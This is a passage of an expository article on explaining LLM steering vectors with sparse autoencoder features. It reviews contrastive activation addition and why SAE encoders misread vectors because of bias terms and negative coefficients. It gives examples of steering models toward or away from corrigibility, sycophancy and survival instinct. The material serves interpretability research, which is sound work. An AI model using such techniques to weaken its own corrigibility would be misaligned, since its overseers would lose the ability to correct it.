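# Explaining steering vectors with sparse autoencoder features and tracing what reads them

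## What is a steering vector, and what would explain it?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely, such as refusing requests, flattering the user or making up facts. The method needs no retraining and a vector can take minutes to compute, so it has become a common tool for controlling and studying models. The method usually works without anyone knowing what the vector contains. The standard recipe compares averages over two kinds of example, so the vector includes whatever differs between them, including differences the researchers did not want.

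Some researchers have tried to explain steering vectors by writing them as sums of directions that people can interpret. Others have followed the vectors through the model to find the parts that respond to them.

### The model that receives the vector

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers wrote. Its values at a given layer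 are the model's *activations* there. Anything added to the stream stays unless a later layer writes the negative of it. This matters for steering because a vector added at layer 13 is part of the input to every later layer.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the quantity

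$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing the streams at the two positions through a matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. This half of the head is the *QK circuit* (query-key), and it determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the *OV circuit* (output-value), which determines what the head copies from there. The two circuits are separable, so a steering vector can change what a head copies without changing where it attends, or the reverse. Each head also works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so most directions one could add make little difference to it.

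The second part is the *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It projects the stream up to a vector that is typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down. Because the function is non-linear, an MLP's response to an added vector depends on what else is in the stream, which makes the response harder to work out than an attention head's.

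### Building a vector and adding it

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. In a question about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, developers propose to make the model use more slang and ask whether it consents. Answer (A) is "Yes, I consent to this change"; answer (B) declines. The question followed by "(A)" and the same question followed by "(B)" make one contrastive pair. The researcher runs the model on both and records the residual stream at the answer letter. The *contrastive steering vector* is the average difference,

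$$v = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[\,a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\,\big],$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the two answers, and $a$ is the activation at the chosen layer. Subtraction removes whatever the two activations have in common. Averaging over hundreds of pairs should wash out most of the rest. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, also randomised which letter went with the behaviour, so that the plain difference between "A" and "B" would tend to cancel.

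To steer, one adds the vector to the stream at the chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v .$$

The sign of $\alpha$ sets the direction of steering and its size sets the strength. On held-out corrigibility questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.45 at $\alpha = -1$. Steering also affects free text. With a sycophancy vector at $\alpha = 2$, the 7B model praised a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert, and at $\alpha = -2$ it advised against the plan. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degrade the writing, which limits how strongly one can steer. Values of $\alpha$ are also not comparable across layers or models, because the scale of the residual stream changes with depth and architecture. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the added vector relative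 to the typical size of the stream at that layer.

### A dictionary for activations

Saying what a vector contains requires some vocabulary, and the individual coordinates of the residual stream do not supply one. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The most popular source of vocabulary is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It has an encoder and a decoder:

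$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder gives every *feature* a score, which is the dot product of the activation with that feature's encoder direction plus a constant, the *encoder bias*. The function $\sigma$ then sets low scores to zero, and the resulting values are the *coefficients*. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 such SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Their training objective penalises both the squared distance between $a$ and $\hat a$ and the number of non-zero coefficients. The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used has 16,384 features, of which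 173 are active on average.

Coefficients are never negative, which suits an ordinary activation, where a concept is either absent or present to some degree. But a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it may well include a decrease in some concept, which would need a negative coefficient. This is one reason the encoder decomposes steering vectors incorrectly. The dictionary also has far more directions than the stream has dimensions, so the same vector can be written as a sum of dictionary entries in infinitely many ways. Any decomposition is a choice among them, usually one that uses few entries.

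The gap between an activation $a$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat a$ is the *reconstruction error*. Lieberum and colleagues measure it by the share of the activations' variance that the SAE misses and by how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A list of active features short enough to read leaves out information that the model uses, so this substitution can make predictions much worse. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a standard SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B raises prediction loss by 0.45 with about 19 features active, 0.28 with about 38, and less than 0.01 with roughly 640.

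A *transcoder* applies the same idea to computation. It predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse features, showing which features the layer responds to and what it outputs in response. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders alongside SAEs for this purpose in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) have since released SAEs and a variant of transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*.

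### Contents and readers

What a steering vector $v$ is made of and what reads it are different questions. To answer the first, we list features and coefficients whose weighted sum is $v$, or close to it. To answer the second, we identify the vector's *readers*, which are the heads, layers and later features whose output changes because $v$ is in their input.

A toy case shows why neither answer gives you the other. Take three features with directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and let $v = 3d_1 + d_2$. Suppose that a single later head responds to these directions, and that its response is the sum of the $d_2$ and $d_3$ coefficients. A perfect decomposition of $v$ puts $d_1$ at the top, with 90% of the squared length. Yet deleting $d_1$ changes nothing, while deleting $d_2$ stops the steering altogether. Anyone who interpreted $v$ by its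 largest feature would have explained the part that does no work. Starting from the head is no better: its response to $v$ is 1, and so is its response to $3d_1 + d_3$, a vector with different contents. (Real models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so a large idle component would dilute the others somewhat.)

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found something close to this in real models. They built vectors from NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a given behaviour counts as taboo, normal or expected, with the letters A, B and C standing for the three labels. They used gradients to find the few directions in the stream along which a small change most alters the model's preference among the letters. They then split the vectors into a part along those directions and a part at right angles to them. The first part held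 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the effect on the choice of letter, while the second held 84.6% and kept 1.0%. A list of contents ranked by size would therefore mostly have described the part with almost no effect on the choice of letter, though that part may affect the model's text in other ways.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a general argument for this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes that relates the outputs to the stream at that layer. If some direction $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically, and we cannot tell them apart from the output. This holds for one prompt and a small $\alpha$, but $J$ changes with the text, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have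 one on another. Their experiments support the argument less strongly than Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. When they added a random orthogonal direction of the same length to a formality vector in Qwen2.5-3B, the output scores moved by 40.9, nearly as much as the 43.7 from steering itself. There may be many directions that have no effect, but one has to test a component before concluding that it is one of them.

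Quite different vectors can also have similar steering effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from the same samples with different prompt formats performed similarly, although their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors may share a small component that the model reads, or their different components may be read by the same parts of the model. Cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations. The output of the parts that read a vector is sometimes easier to interpret than the vector itself. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha projected a refusal vector onto the model's vocabulary and got gibberish. When they projected what certain attention heads write in response to the vector, they got words such as "forbidding"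 and "never".

The search for readers has tools of its own. One can run the model with and without steering, copy a single internal activation from one run into the other, and see how far the output moves. Doing this for every component is slow, so researchers commonly use *attribution patching*, which estimates the result by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The connections with the highest scores form a candidate *circuit* $C$. Its *faithfulness* is the share of the steering effect that survives when only $C$ may carry it,

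$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $\emptyset$ is the unsteered model, and $m$ scores the steered behaviour. Cheng and colleagues use for $m$ the model's preference for the next token it would pick with steering over the one it would pick without. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit carries the full effect.

### What an explanation would be good for

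The most practical use of explaining a steering vector is catching *confounds*, which are things the vector represents only because they happened to be in its examples. The questions used to build the corrigibility vector all concern changes to a language model, so, as Mayne and colleagues note, the vector may contain features for computing and language modelling as well as willingness to accept correction. The steering scores would be just as good with or without those extra features.

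Gao and colleagues found a confound without decomposing their NormBank vectors, by keeping the vectors fixed and changing which letter stood for which label. A vector that represented "expected" should have pushed the models toward whichever letter now meant expected. Under all five reassignments, the vectors pushed more strongly toward the original letters than toward the intended labels. In one reassignment, steering moved the models slightly away from the intended label (−0.97, against +3.07 along the original letters). The pairs used to extract the vectors had always used the same letter for the same label, a problem that randomising the letters guards against. The result also varies with the data. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning of the labels.

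Steering may also have side effects. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Panickssery and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.63 on the correct answer without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector and its sign. This is mostly reassuring, but a benchmark detects only the damage it tests for, and a list of what a vector contains might suggest where else to look. Overlap between vectors is one likely source of side effects. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering several values at once, starts from the premise that different values can produce similar vectors. Steering one value then also shifts the other, and if the two vectors lie along the same axis, reweighting them cannot separate their effects.

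Some behaviours steer much better than others. The recipe that raised corrigibility from 0.57 to 0.83 in Llama 2 13B Chat slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no relation between how well steering worked and how far apart the positive and negative activations were. Consistency among the examples is a better predictor. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the behaviours that steered best were those whose individual differences $a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)$ pointed roughly the same way as their average, and steering these behaviours also backfired on fewer prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirmed the pattern and attributed unreliability to inconsistent direction, with inconsistent length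 playing little role. Cosine similarity can show that the differences point in different directions, but not why. The questions might mix two behaviours, or the model might handle some of them through another concept. Finding out requires knowing which features the differences contain.

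## What did the first decompositions find?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made some of the first attempts to write steering vectors as SAE features. In April 2024, Conmy and Nanda's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* decomposed two vectors from an earlier blog post, one for anger and one for weddings. Both steer GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The DeepMind post is a set of research notes that the team said fell short of its bar for a full paper.

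The earlier blog post built each vector from a single pair of prompts, whereas contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of pairs. Its method takes the difference between the two residual streams at every token position and adds these differences to the first few positions of a new prompt. Each "vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, and it retains the effects of incidental differences in wording between the two prompts. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that averaging over more pairs would cancel more of the spurious features. The team replied that this was a good hypothesis but that they hadn't tried it.

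Conmy and Nanda were testing the SAE as much as the steering vectors. An SAE might learn directions that describe clusters in a model's activations without the model using them. If adding or removing one feature changes the output as its label predicts, that is evidence that the feature does something in the model. They took their results as tentative evidence of this. A later post in their team's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said the team was giving SAE research a lower priority.

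### The dictionary and the two measures

The SAEs had 131,072 features, about 82 for every dimension of GPT-2 XL's residual stream, with around 60 active at a time. When Conmy and Nanda replaced the stream at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's average prediction loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06, equivalent to giving the correct next token about 16% less probability. They also report this as 97.5% of the loss "recovered", which compares the rise with the damage from setting the whole stream to zero. Zeroing the stream pushes the loss above 10, so even a mediocre SAE would score well, and another part of the same post describes the measure as not very useful for residual stream SAEs. More than half the features were also *dead*, meaning they almost never became active.

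Conmy and Nanda compared vectors by testing whether the steering worked and whether it broke the model. To test whether it worked, they sampled continuations of a prompt, called *rollouts*, and counted a rollout as successful if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "idiot" for anger. To test for damage, they added the vector while running the model on ordinary text and measured its prediction loss on the tokens after the steered positions. They used existing text rather than the model's own output because a broken model that repeats one word forever predicts that output almost perfectly.

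Stronger steering usually raises both success and loss, so comparing two vectors at one strength is not very informative. Conmy and Nanda varied the strength and plotted success against loss, which gives a curve for each vector. One vector is a *Pareto improvement* over another if it can match every success rate the other reaches at a lower loss, or beat it at the same loss. Suppose one vector gets angry words into 60% of rollouts at a loss of 3.2, and another reaches 60% at a loss of 3.5. The first is better at that success rate, but it is a Pareto improvement only if it is also better at the others. If the curves cross, which vector is better depends on how much loss is acceptable.

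### One feature for anger

The anger vector is the difference between the activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". GPT-2 XL splits "Anger" into two tokens, "An" and "ger", and Conmy and Nanda looked at the features active on "ger". The strongest feature accounted for 16% of the summed activation on that token. Its meaning was clear from the texts that activated it most and from the output words its direction made more likely. They then added only this feature's direction to prompts beginning "I think you're", at the token "think".

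The single feature was a Pareto improvement over the whole vector, so the rest of the vector, including everything that came from subtracting "Calm", made the steering worse on balance. This is an ideal result for decomposition, because the part with the obvious label was also the part that worked.

Counting angry words is a crude test of steering. Conmy and Nanda show the first four rollouts at the steering strength that produced the most angry words. In one, the model calls the reader a fool, but the rollout counts as a failure because "fool" wasn't on the word list. In another, which counts as a success, the model calls the reader an idiot and then moves on to a story about a package arriving at the house.

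A later experiment did not reproduce the pattern. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma 2 2B towards nine topics and had GPT-4o mini rate each continuation for topic and for coherence. They multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1 and took the best score over all steering strengths. The contrastive vector scored higher than a single feature on seven of the nine topics. For anger it scored 0.17 and the single feature 0.08, while for weddings the single feature scored higher, 0.26 to 0.18. A single well-labelled feature clearly doesn't beat the full vector as a rule, but it is hard to say why the results differed from the earlier ones, because the model, dictionary, prompts and scoring had all changed.

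### What the wedding vector contained

The wedding vector is the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and those on "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Conmy and Nanda listed the features with the largest positive coefficients at each position in the first prompt, after accounting for what the second prompt cancelled.

| Token | Features and their coefficients |
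|---|---|
| talk | the word "talk" (56) |
| about | the word "about" (43) |
| weddings | "wedding(s)" (63.1); a second "wedding(s)" feature (37); plurals (25); no clear meaning (23); "dings" after "Wed" (14); text after phrases like "talking about" (9.5) |
| constantly | the word "constantly" (31); "consistently", "routinely" and similar (18); the ending "-ly" (14); text after phrases like "talking about" (13) |
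| padding space | spaces (64); spaces again (19.8); text after "talking" or "speaking" (9.8) |

Encouragingly, nearly all of these features are easy to interpret, but most have nothing to do with weddings. The three wedding features make up about a quarter of the total. The largest entry is a feature for spaces, which appears only because the shorter prompt needed padding to match the length of the longer one. Many of the other features track a particular word or ending, which Conmy and Nanda thought was probably too low-level to help with steering.

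The list also shows *feature splitting*, where an SAE spreads one concept over several similar features. Two features respond to "wedding" or "weddings", and two more respond to spaces.

Subtraction had already removed some of the clutter. Both prompts strongly activated certain features that are active on more than half of all tokens, but each had a coefficient below 5 after subtraction.

### Removing irrelevant features

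The two space features were obvious candidates for removal. Conmy and Nanda *projected them out* of the original vector, which means deleting whatever part of it lies along their directions. For one direction $d$ of length one, the result is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d .$$

The edited vector was a Pareto improvement over the original. It also removed the stray double spaces that appeared in continuations generated with the original vector.

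This edit doesn't need a good SAE, because it uses only the directions of two features and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. But someone has to know which features are irrelevant. That was unusually easy here because the spaces were an artefact of how the vector was made.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, automated that judgement. They built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 3 8B Instruct, including sycophancy and corrigibility, from only 50 contrastive pairs each. They took the features that were more active on the positive examples than on the negative ones, about 112 per behaviour, and gave GPT-4o mini a short description of each. It judged about 104 of them irrelevant. For a vector that favours immediate rewards, "urgency and limited time" was relevant and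 "numeric values or statistical data" was not. They also searched the rest of the dictionary for relevant features that the examples had missed. The refined vector is

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}},$$

where $v_{\text{noise}}$ is a weighted average of the irrelevant directions and $v_{\text{useful}}$ is an average of the missing relevant ones. Unlike projection, this subtracts a chosen amount of the irrelevant directions, which may be more or less than the vector contains.

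Removing the irrelevant features raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%. Adding the missing ones to the original vector raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. The gain from removal is smaller than it looks. Each behaviour had 50 test questions, so 3.6 percentage points is nine more successes out of 250, and Wang and colleagues tuned the scaling factors separately for each behaviour. Removal helped a little on all five behaviours, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, if over 90% of the features were noise, one might expect deleting them to matter more. Perhaps most of them have little effect on the model, like the idle component in the earlier toy case, or perhaps some contributed to the behaviour even though their labels sounded irrelevant.

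### Keeping only the relevant ones

Conmy and Nanda had already found reason to distrust labels when they tried the opposite edit on the wedding vector. From the SAE's decomposition of the positive prompt, they kept only seven features: three for weddings, two for "constantly" and its synonyms, and two for text that follows phrases like "talking about". They then scaled these features up, some to more than 30 times their original coefficients. The original vector clearly beat this set of obvious features across the whole curve, even though the obvious feature for anger had beaten the full anger vector.

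To check whether the SAE had lost whatever made the wedding vector work, Conmy and Nanda passed each prompt's activations through the SAE separately and used the difference between the two outputs as the steering vector, without selecting features. This steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. The reconstruction therefore loses something but keeps most of the steering effect, so the problem was largely which features they had kept.

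They then cut the vector down to find the features that mattered. Keeping each prompt's ten strongest features at each of the last three token positions was enough. Using only the ten strongest from the positive prompt gave a weak vector. Adding the top three or five features active on the negative prompt but not the positive one improved it greatly. These features have negative coefficients in the steering vector, so steering pushes the model away from them.

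Nothing about the added features suggested weddings. The first three seemed to represent interpretable properties of the word "constantly" at the end of the negative prompt. They probably appear partly because the negative sentence is two words longer, so its final "constantly" lines up with a padding space in the positive prompt and nothing cancels it. This doesn't explain why pushing the model away from "constantly" would make it talk about weddings more, and Conmy and Nanda could not explain it either. They suggested that the features might affect the model in some unexpected way, or that their two measures might be misleading.

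A more basic flaw in the hand-picked set was that it came entirely from the positive prompt, so it left out everything that the subtraction takes away. Researchers now routinely include that part. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) give the usual formula as the sum of the features that are more active on positive examples, minus the sum of those more active on negative ones. They choose the features by statistics instead of by label, for example by the difference in average activation between the positive and negative examples. With Llama 2 7B, a vector built this way changed the sentiment of the output 59.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary contrastive vector.

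Statistical scores don't fully solve the selection problem. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success first rose and then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the 50 top-scoring features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100 in the ranking. Some of these sets beat the actual top 100, though with 32 draws a few would probably do so by luck. They attribute the results to feature splitting. If an SAE divides a concept among several similar features, some of those features may steer well and still score poorly. Adding the close neighbours of high-scoring features raised the success rate in all 24 of their comparisons, usually by less than two percentage points. Splitting doesn't account for the features of "constantly", but it may account for part of what the hand-picked wedding vector was missing, since someone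 choosing features by label could easily overlook a few of the similar ones.

The same post also described *gradient pursuit*, an algorithm that picks features for a given vector without using the SAE's encoder. Conmy and Nanda did not use it on the anger and wedding vectors. They used the encoder, which was trained on ordinary activations, and mostly gave it such activations by running the two prompts through it separately. The obvious shortcut is to put the steering vector itself into the encoder and see which features are active.

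## Why does an autoencoder misread a steering vector?

An SAE's encoder gives nearly the same list of features for a steering vector as for a vector of zeros. Mayne and colleagues showed this in November 2024 and traced the failure to two causes. First, a steering vector is very unlike the activations that an SAE learns to decompose, so the encoder's constant bias term far outweighs it. Second, a steering vector can point away from a feature, which an SAE can't represent because its coefficients can't be negative.

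### The vector and the dictionary

Mayne and colleagues' main example was a corrigibility vector for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, built from 290 contrastive pairs. To choose a layer, they added each layer's vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how strongly the model preferred the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions. The slope of the line through the seven results is the vector's *steerability*, which was highest at layer 14. The vector they decomposed does steer the model, so a flaw in the vector wouldn't explain a bad decomposition.

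The SAE came from Gemma Scope and uses *JumpReLU*, which leaves a feature's score unchanged if it is above that feature's threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The thresholds in this SAE are between 1.12 and 9.86. Because an active feature's coefficient is its full score, subtracting the encoder bias leaves exactly what the steering vector contributes.

Google trained the SAE on the base model, but the vector comes from the instruction-tuned one. This mismatch probably matters little. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the instruction-tuned model's activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model. Prediction loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. For the 2B model, they had no SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version to compare with, but the base model's SAEs reconstructed that version's activations well.

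### A vector of zeros

Steering vectors are short compared with a model's activations. Mayne and colleagues measured the length of layer 14 activations over 200,000 tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and found that the corrigibility vector was much shorter than any of them. The encoder adds the same bias for every input, so the bias makes up a larger share of each score when the input is short.

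The extreme case is a vector of zeros. A correct decomposition of it would have no active features, so any that are active must come from the bias. The table compares the five strongest features for the zero vector with the five strongest for the corrigibility vector. Two features appear on only one of the lists, so we know only that their activation for the other vector is no higher than that of the fifth feature on its list.

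| Feature | Zero vector | Corrigibility vector | Due to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | at most 10.74 | 22.64 | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 10.74 | 11.35 | 0.61 |
| 15471 | 11.84 | at most 11.35 | −0.49 or lower |

The steering vector accounts for about 6% of feature 4888's coefficient and about 1% of feature 15603's. The coefficients of the four features on both lists add up to 161.62 for the corrigibility vector, and the zero vector alone produces 155.54, or 96%, of that total.

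If we reverse the vector by subtracting its contributions instead of adding them, feature 4888 gets 83.08 and feature 15603 gets 35.54. So a vector that makes the model more corrigible and one that makes it less corrigible would both appear to consist mainly of feature 4888.

Mayne and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the decomposition reflects only the encoder bias, because at least half the coefficient of feature 12695 comes from the steering vector. But this feature ranks third, behind two that would top the list for almost any short vector. Mayne and colleagues don't say what feature 12695 represents, so it is hard to tell whether it is related to corrigibility.

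The other six vectors tested were for sycophancy, survival instinct, coordination with other AIs, myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and hallucination. Features 4888 and 15603 were the top two for all six, with the coefficient of 4888 ranging from 81.73 for hallucination to 101.77 for refusal. The hallucination result is the most misleading of the seven. Feature 4888 is the vector's top feature, but its coefficient is lower than the zero vector's 89.06, so the vector itself contributes −7.33. This means the hallucination vector points away from the encoder's direction for that feature.

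Here too, some of the autoencoder's output does reflect the steering vector. For myopic reward, feature 4107 has a coefficient of 28.95, of which at least 18.21 comes from the vector. Such features can only be found by comparing with the zero vector, which takes one extra run of the encoder. The same control is useful for other tools that have a bias. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) applied it to small adapters that let a language model describe an activation in words, and reports that one adapter still produced descriptions such as "numerical values and measurements" when given a zero vector.

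### Where the bias comes from

A bias of almost 90 looks odd in an SAE whose thresholds are all below 10. It makes more sense once we know how Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAE. During training, the SAE subtracts a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from each activation before encoding it, and the decoder adds the same vector back at the end. After training, they folded the subtraction into the encoder bias, so that people using the SAE would not have to do it themselves. Apart from a rescaling constant, the step is

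$$W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,a + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}),$$

and the bracket on the right is the encoder bias in the published SAE.

The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ should end up near the middle of the activations. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the best value of $b_{\text{dec}}$ for an idealised SAE with near-perfect reconstruction is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. A trained SAE will only approximate this, but the result suggests that the encoder in effect describes how an activation differs from a typical one.

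When the input is a steering vector $v$, the encoder represents how it differs from a typical activation, $v - b_{\text{dec}}$. Because $v$ is so short, this difference is nearly $-b_{\text{dec}}$, which is what a zero vector would give. Features 4888 and 15603 therefore mostly help represent the difference between a typical activation and zero. The decoder adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back, so it could reconstruct the steering vector well from a list of features that would be useless as an explanation.

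Mayne and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of the *default component*, the part of an activation that is present whatever the prompt. On random text from the Pile, activations are on average strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888. The feature's encoder bias, which they give as 86.20, cancels this, so the final score is usually around zero. The activations for both prompts in a contrastive pair contain the default component, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The encoder still adds 86.20 to the result, even though the negative part that the bias normally cancels is gone.

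(The bias of 86.20 and the zero vector's coefficient of 89.06 should be the same number, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The gap is small beside either figure, but it is about half of what the corrigibility vector contributes to this feature, so that contribution may be less exact than the table suggests.)

### Scaling the vector or dropping the bias

If the vector is too short, the natural fix is to lengthen it until it matches an ordinary activation. With the vector multiplied by $k$, the score of feature 4888 becomes

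$$5.98\,k + 89.06 .$$

At $k = 10$ the score is 148.86, and the vector accounts for 40% of it, up from 6%. But the score is now further from the values near zero that ordinary activations produce. An ordinary activation scores near zero because its default component contributes about −86. Scaling corrects the vector's length but can't supply this missing component, because multiplying 5.98 by a positive $k$ always gives a positive number.

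For the hallucination vector, the answer also depends on the scale $k$, which is arbitrary. Feature 4888 scores $-7.33\,k + 89.06$, which is 52.41 at $k = 5$, 15.76 at $k = 10$ and negative above about $k = 12$. So the feature that ranks first at the vector's original length drops off the list if we scale the vector enough.

As $k$ grows, the bias matters less, and the ranking of features approaches the one we'd get without it. It seems simpler to drop the bias and compute $\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,v)$. This would fix several problems: a zero vector would have no active features, the hallucination vector would no longer contain feature 4888, and feature 12695 would rank above 4888 for corrigibility.

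The bias offsets the default component, but it also combines with the threshold to set how high a dot product must be before a feature counts as active. Almost any vector has a non-zero dot product with almost every encoder direction, and roughly half of these will be positive by chance, which could mean thousands of accidental positive scores across 16,384 features. Without the bias, only the thresholds can filter them out, and the SAE learned its thresholds on activations of ordinary length. At the corrigibility vector's original length, the contributions of 0.40 and 0.61 in the table are below even the lowest threshold. At ten times that length they are 4.0 and 6.1, which might be enough to activate the features. So someone who drops the bias still has to choose a scale for the vector.

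The encoder's directions are another problem, because the SAE learned them from ordinary activations too. Some evidence suggests that features lose their usual meaning on unfamiliar inputs, even when those inputs are real activations. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small against a condition that follows from optimal training, which is roughly that no feature should be active only when some other feature is. On text like the training data, none of 14 million pairs of features violated it. Violations appeared when the SAE received activations from other layers, and were more common for layers further from layer 8. They also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that represented islands and beaches on the training text was active on nested indentation in code.

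A difference between two activations is arguably further from the autoencoder's training data than a page of code is, so the labels of features found in it deserve at least as much suspicion. One response is to train on steering vectors directly, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does with an SAE that has no decoder bias.

Adding the steering vector to a real activation would restore the default component without retraining. One could encode the activation with and without the vector and see which coefficients change. But the result may depend on the activation, a problem that also arises with negative coefficients.

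### Features the vector points away from

Even a perfectly familiar input would leave the problem of sign. Suppose that an SAE decomposes the activations on a positive and a negative prompt correctly, with coefficients $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ for the feature with direction $d_i$. Their difference is

$$a^+ - a^- = \sum_i (c_i^+ - c_i^-)\,d_i .$$

The difference is negative for any feature that is more active on the negative prompt. For example, if the model has a feature for objecting, we would expect a corrigibility vector to lower that feature's activation.

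To find out how common this is, Mayne and colleagues ran the SAE on the positive and negative prompts separately and compared the results. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. They also averaged the differences over each dataset and counted the negative ones among the 100 largest:

| Behaviour | Negative features among the 100 largest |
|---|---|
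| Corrigibility | 58 |
| Sycophancy | 56 |
| Hallucination | 55 |
| Myopic reward | 51 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 50 |
| Refusal | 47 |
| Survival instinct | 44 |

The cut-off of 100 is arbitrary, but other cut-offs gave similar results. It isn't surprising that the counts are close to half, because the researcher chooses which answer to call "positive". Swapping the two answers turns $v$ into $-v$ and reverses every sign, so if most coefficients were positive for corrigibility, most would be negative for its opposite.

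An SAE gives all these negative features a coefficient of zero, the same as it gives features unrelated to the vector, so a reader of the decomposition can't tell the suppressed features from the unrelated ones.

The counts don't measure how much the omission matters for steering. They are based on ranking features by how much their activity differs between prompts, and a feature can differ a lot without affecting the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues call these differences an indication of what the vector contains, not a ground truth. The wedding vector is better evidence of how much the omission matters, since adding a few features from the negative prompt greatly improved the steering.

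### Spurious features

Leaving out negative features can also make the rest of the list wrong, because a missing negative coefficient can reappear as a positive coefficient on some other feature.

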